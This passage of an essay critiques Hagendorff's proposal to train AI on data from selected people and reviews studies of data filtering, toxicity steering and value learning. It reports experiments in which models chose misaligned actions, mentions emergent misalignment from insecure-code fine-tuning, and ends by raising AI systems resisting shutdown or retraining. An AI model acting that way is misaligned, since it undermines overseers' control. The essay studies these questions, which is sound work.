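Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the texts didn't cover and persisted after post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Bad examples had no effect on behavior in the held-out scenarios, and after post-training the model trained with them did better than the one trained on the ordinary mixture.

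This is the best evidence here that good conduct in the data can improve a machine, and the design isolates the effect of the text's content fairly well. But the researchers trained each variant only once, and choosing between two written options is a simple test. Tice and colleagues also report that the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

The good examples were also quite unlike the data Hagendorff wants, which would record what people did. Other language models wrote the examples as teaching material about imaginary AI systems. The filtered model isn't a clean test of removing bad conduct either, because the filter removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI as well as unfavorable discussion.

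Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, and the result weighs against simply removing toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic language while it writes. The table gives automated toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one of their two tests.

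| Correction applied | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The clean model was less toxic without correction, as Hagendorff would predict, but the model trained on data that included 4chan did better with any of these corrections. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough toxic text to form a distinct internal representation of toxicity, which a correction can then suppress without disturbing much else. In line with this, they could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data.

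When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one with 4chan data, while weak steering made them only slightly worse. The best proportion may well differ for a larger model.

For Hagendorff's language example, the result means that the value of filtering depends on whether the model is corrected after pretraining. Removing toxic text makes sense if a company uses a model straight from pretraining. But companies now usually correct their models before release, and in that case keeping some toxic text may help.

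Bad conduct also proved useful in the Waymo experiment, where simulated collisions taught the model what to avoid, and probably in the one by Tice and colleagues, whose good examples often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it. None of these developers left the bad conduct as the right answer. Waymo penalized it, the synthetic texts had the AI reject it, and Li and colleagues corrected for it later. Hagendorff's options of excluding and downgrading records don't allow for this. Giving a record a weight between 0 and 1 can reduce or remove its influence, but it can't teach a model to avoid what the record shows.

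### Removing bad data and choosing good people

Hagendorff assumes that bad data can do harm, that removing it helps, and that data from better people helps more. The studies support the first claim. Fine-tuning on insecure code worsened models' behavior well beyond coding, and 4chan text made uncorrected models more toxic. But the harm isn't automatic, since the bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had only a small, temporary effect.

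The second claim is true in some circumstances. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more. Removing toxic text made later correction less effective. The movie experiment suggests that a platform should rely less on rushed choices, though the researchers compared rushed data with unhurried data and did not test removing rushed choices from a mixture.

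None of these studies tests the third claim, which is the distinctive part of Hagendorff's proposal. Suppose a carmaker has already deleted every dangerous maneuver from its records, leaving only acceptable driving from the reckless drivers. Keeping only the careful drivers would improve the car only if their ordinary driving was better in some way the first filter missed, perhaps because they brake a little earlier. That is plausible, but the carmaker would also lose data, including some examples of the recoveries that the Waymo model lacked.

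To find out, the carmaker could train two otherwise identical models on the same number of records, all screened for dangerous maneuvers. One model would learn from drivers chosen for their character and experience, and the other from drivers chosen at random. If the first didn't drive more safely, there would be little reason to profile the drivers.

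## Whose conduct counts as good, and what it tells a machine about human values

Even if a carmaker proved that driving software learns better from careful drivers, someone would still have to decide whose conduct counts as good for training a news feed or a chatbot. Three of Hagendorff's seven objections concern who makes that decision and who is disadvantaged by it.

### Ranking people and deciding for them

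The objection to ranking draws on marketing, where companies score customers and treat some as "targets" and others as "waste", terms Hagendorff takes from Joseph Turow. Hagendorff agrees that such scoring often ignores equal opportunity and justice, but he argues that judging behavior isn't wrong in itself, since ethics also involves it, and that the marketers' tools could be used for better purposes.

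Hagendorff doesn't think developers need much moral philosophy. He suggests that intuitions can serve as a "compass" except in complicated dilemmas, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that intuition drives most moral judgments. He adds that people rarely contest the attraction poles, such as impulse control or concern for others.

Haidt's theory describes how people reach moral judgments, but it doesn't show that those judgments are right or that people agree on them. In their research on moral disagreement, Haidt and his colleagues found that American liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave about as much weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity as to those two. A development team's intuitions are therefore mainly a guide to what people like its members think.

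The charge of paternalism is that a small group decides what is good for everyone else without their consent. Hagendorff first replies that he wants to benefit as many people as possible, which doesn't answer the charge, since paternalists usually mean well. His second, better reply is that developers already build values into software that affects millions of people, often without noticing, so they should at least choose those values carefully. He wants them to work with social scientists, psychologists, ethicists and standards bodies, with a broader coalition when the stakes are higher.

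Hagendorff is right that nobody can avoid the choice, since a shop that learns from every customer also promotes something. But he overlooks letting users choose. The shop could train a second recommender on data from health-conscious customers and let each shopper decide whether to switch it on. This wouldn't work for cars, because other road users bear part of the risk, but it would suit several of his applications better than having a coalition of experts decide.

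For language models, it is often hard to tell whether anyone chose the values deliberately. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend not to disclose the code or results of their data filters. Recent reports often describe the filtering only in general terms.

### When a task justifies a bias

Hagendorff's method skews data on purpose, so critics could call it discriminatory. He concedes that it puts people at a "disadvantage" if their data reflect, for example, low education, bad language or impulsiveness. He defends this with an example from Dutta and colleagues, in which a fire department requires candidates to lift heavy weights. The department will hire more men than women, but this bias is considered acceptable because strength is critical to the job.

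The example works because the department tests for strength. If it skipped the lifting test and preferred men, it would be discriminating in the ordinary sense. Hagendorff's procedure often relies on a similar proxy when it uses education or typing errors to gauge a person's judgment. He himself writes that social position is in large part "hereditary" and that injustice can affect it, so a filter that favors educated people partly rewards them for the families they were born into.

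Text is a good test of his defense because developers already filter it for quality on a large scale. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then scored new texts by how closely they resembled the first group. That group overlaps heavily with the professionally written and edited text that Hagendorff recommends.

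The researchers applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. In an analysis of 968 of the schools, newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores were about one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

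The effects add up, however. By the study's coefficients, a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county where 70% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000 would be about 14 points ahead of a school of 500 in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Still, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter was far from a simple detector of wealth.

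The filter's scores varied with topic and style, and it had no information about where the writers lived. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. Students at better-off schools may write more often on the topics and in the style that the filter scores highly.

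These preferences do not appear to track something a language model needs, which might have justified them. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction. On English exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

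Hagendorff could reply that he would select texts by publisher, which would exclude the unreliable outlets. That would probably solve the factuality problem, but it wouldn't change who gets published. Gururangan and colleagues note that racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but only 17% of newsroom staff.

Developers could also reply that quality filters work. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the filters reliably improve models' performance on later tests, although not because the filtered text is closer to the trusted collections. The improvement is a good reason to filter, but it doesn't make each filter's biases critical to the task. To use the firefighter defense, a developer would have to show that a fairer filter does worse.

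In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, some for quality and some for English, on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. When they used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality.

Privilege alone doesn't explain some of the results, however. The filters' scores had no significant relationship with a country's economic output, and a page's topic often mattered more than who made it. Pages by individuals also scored higher than pages by organizations, partly because many organizations' pages list products. This result also fits poorly with Hagendorff's expectation that text by laypeople will be worse than text by professionals.

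Newer filters have similar problems. Many use a small program trained to predict how a larger language model would rate a page's educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters they tested then gave higher scores on average, and roughly 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, passed only after the rewrite.

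In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The exact count is uncertain because the program that identified the dialect makes many mistakes. The comparison used texts that the program labeled with at least 80% confidence. In another dataset, native speakers found clear features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts that met this threshold.

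Even filters against hateful or sexual text can work against the groups they should protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one such filter had flagged. A common list of banned words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though two people are too few to settle which sentences are harmful.

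This shows that a developer who tries to select for quality can end up selecting for a topic, a style or a dialect, but it doesn't rule out a fair filter for conduct.

### How far people agree

Hagendorff's replies depend heavily on agreement. He expects a broad coalition to keep the selected values in line with "democratic consensuses". Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, shows how hard this can be. It labels descriptions of actions as good, bad or neutral, and was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, mostly about everyday situations.

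Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted standard moral questionnaires for Delphi. Delphi's answers put care and fairness first and loyalty last. They supported counting everyone's welfare equally but opposed harming one person for a greater good. The researchers concluded that Delphi mirrors the morality of "young, liberal, highly-educated Westerners", the kind of people who provided most of the judgments it was trained on. They inferred the annotators' political views from general statistics about crowd workers because the datasets didn't record them. Delphi's answers were also inconsistent, and it labeled putting ketchup on a Caesar salad as wrong.

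Delphi's developers wanted diverse judgments but still got a model with a particular outlook. Hagendorff would deliberately narrow the range of people who supply training data, for instance by preferring social media users with higher education and moderate views.

His later work makes the appeal to consensus harder to defend. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because those aims overlap with progressive values. He notes that guidelines for training such models leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, but he doesn't regard this as a fault, since he considers neutrality "neither feasible nor desirable".

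Hagendorff admits that many studies of political bias in language models use poor methods, but he finds their number convincing. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), one of the recent studies, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that the models leaned toward left-leaning parties, with the strongest lean in larger models.

In 2021, Hagendorff listed openness among the traits whose value people seldom dispute. In 2025, he cited research finding that left-leaning people score higher on it and presented this as an ethical advantage. A platform that preferred data from open people would therefore tend to select left-leaning users. Conscientiousness, another of his attraction poles, might have the opposite effect, because conservatives tend to score higher on it.

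Hagendorff could coherently say that his values are correct even where many people reject them, but he would then have to argue for the values themselves. He would need that argument most for social media, because he wants platforms to judge which views are extreme, and people disagree about that.

### Conduct, judgments and principles

Value alignment researchers try to make AI systems act according to human values. Hagendorff's 2021 paper doesn't discuss their work, but his proposal can be read as one answer to where a machine's values should come from. He would take them from what selected people do. Developers of language models also use people's judgments, for example by having them compare two answers and training the model toward the preferred one. Another option is to write principles and train the model to follow them.

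Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan is good. The developer could collect replies that respected advisers gave to real clients. These would show how skilled people handle the problem, but they would cover only situations that advisers have met and recorded.

The developer could instead ask people which of two replies they prefer. This works for any situation that someone can describe, though many people might choose the more flattering reply. Anyone can read and dispute a written principle, such as "point out serious flaws kindly", but this principle doesn't specify which flaws are serious. Fraser and colleagues make the same point about "thou shall not kill", which needs exceptions for self-defense, perhaps for killing spiders, and for figurative uses such as "killing time".

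In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compares several things an AI system could follow: people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests, or moral values. Gabriel points out that people sometimes prefer things that harm themselves or others, so behavior alone is a poor guide. Hagendorff rejects *n* = *all* for a similar reason.

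Hagendorff looks for better people to learn from, whereas Gabriel thinks people will go on disagreeing about morality, so he looks for principles they could accept as fair despite their different beliefs. Gabriel considers several ways to find them, including an agreement based on human rights and methods for combining people's views, such as voting. Hagendorff's coalition would need some procedure of this kind, but he doesn't specify one.

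There is also a technical problem with learning values from behavior. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analyzed it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π:

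*p*(*R*) = π

Many combinations of *p* and *R* produce the same π. A driver who cuts a corner may want to save time, or may want to stay in the lane and misjudge the bend. If everything the driver wants is reversed, so that *R* becomes −*R*, and the planner is replaced by one that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the two reversals cancel out and the behavior is the same. So no amount of driving data can distinguish a competent driver who wants to arrive safely from one who wants to crash but always acts against that goal.

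Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't, in general, rule out the second driver, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. To infer what people want, an observer has to assume something about how they make mistakes, and that assumption can't come from the behavior itself.

Hagendorff's method avoids modeling human error. It selects people who are thought to make fewer mistakes and trains the machine on what they do, without working out what they want. But choosing these people still relies on an assumption about error. For example, a carmaker must already know what good driving is to decide that calm drivers make fewer mistakes than aggressive ones.

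### Whether the data add anything to the criterion

This invites the objection, which Hagendorff doesn't answer, that his method is circular. A shop that selects health-conscious customers has already decided that health matters, so it can't learn this from their purchases. If those customers bought mostly sweets, the developers would conclude that their software had picked the wrong people, not that sweets are healthy. The shop might as well rank products directly by nutritional value, much as Waymo's engineers added a penalty for collisions.

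Hagendorff comes close to identifying the problem when he describes his method as a combination of two approaches. Developers choose the data by ethical criteria (top-down), and the machine then learns from "morally praiseworthy examples" (bottom-up). But the developers have to decide which examples are praiseworthy, so on this description the values come from them, and the machine learns from the data how to act on those values.

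The best reply is that people can often recognize good conduct without being able to put it into rules. Patients may know which doctor broke bad news to them well, but few could write instructions for doing it. If a hospital recorded the doctors whom patients recommended, with everyone's consent, the recordings would contain each doctor's wording, pauses and order of explanation, which the criterion "patients recommended this doctor" doesn't specify.

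The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed a theory along these lines in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). She argues that people can identify moral exemplars, such as heroes and saints, through admiration that survives reflection, and then study them to find out what makes them good. Similarly, people could talk about water long before they knew its chemical composition, because they could point to some and mean "stuff like that". If she is right, people can choose exemplars and then learn values from them that they couldn't have stated beforehand.

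But Zagzebski's theory supports a different procedure from Hagendorff's. Her exemplars are people whom others admire after careful thought. Hagendorff's software would select people by education, impulsiveness or spelling, the kind of explicit criteria the reply was meant to avoid. The hospital example is closer to her theory because patients choose the doctors. But different patients may admire different doctors, so the developer would still have to decide whose admiration counts. Zagzebski also considers motives central to what makes a person admirable, and a log of clicks or steering angles doesn't record them.

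Hagendorff doesn't make this argument. He hopes that machines' outputs will correspond to "ethical virtues" and lists friendliness, truthfulness and literacy among his examples. But he doesn't build on virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character. The philosophers he cites on ideal moral conduct are Kant, Habermas and Rawls, whose theories are mainly about principles and fair procedures.

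Even well-chosen exemplars can't help where no person has faced the situation. No human adviser has talked with a million people at once, worked alongside thousands of identical copies, or had to decide whether to resist being switched off and retrained. Developers can still ask people what an AI system should do in such cases, or write a principle for it, but they can't collect records of good people doing it. Tice and colleagues used stories written by other language models as examples of AI systems behaving well in situations like these.
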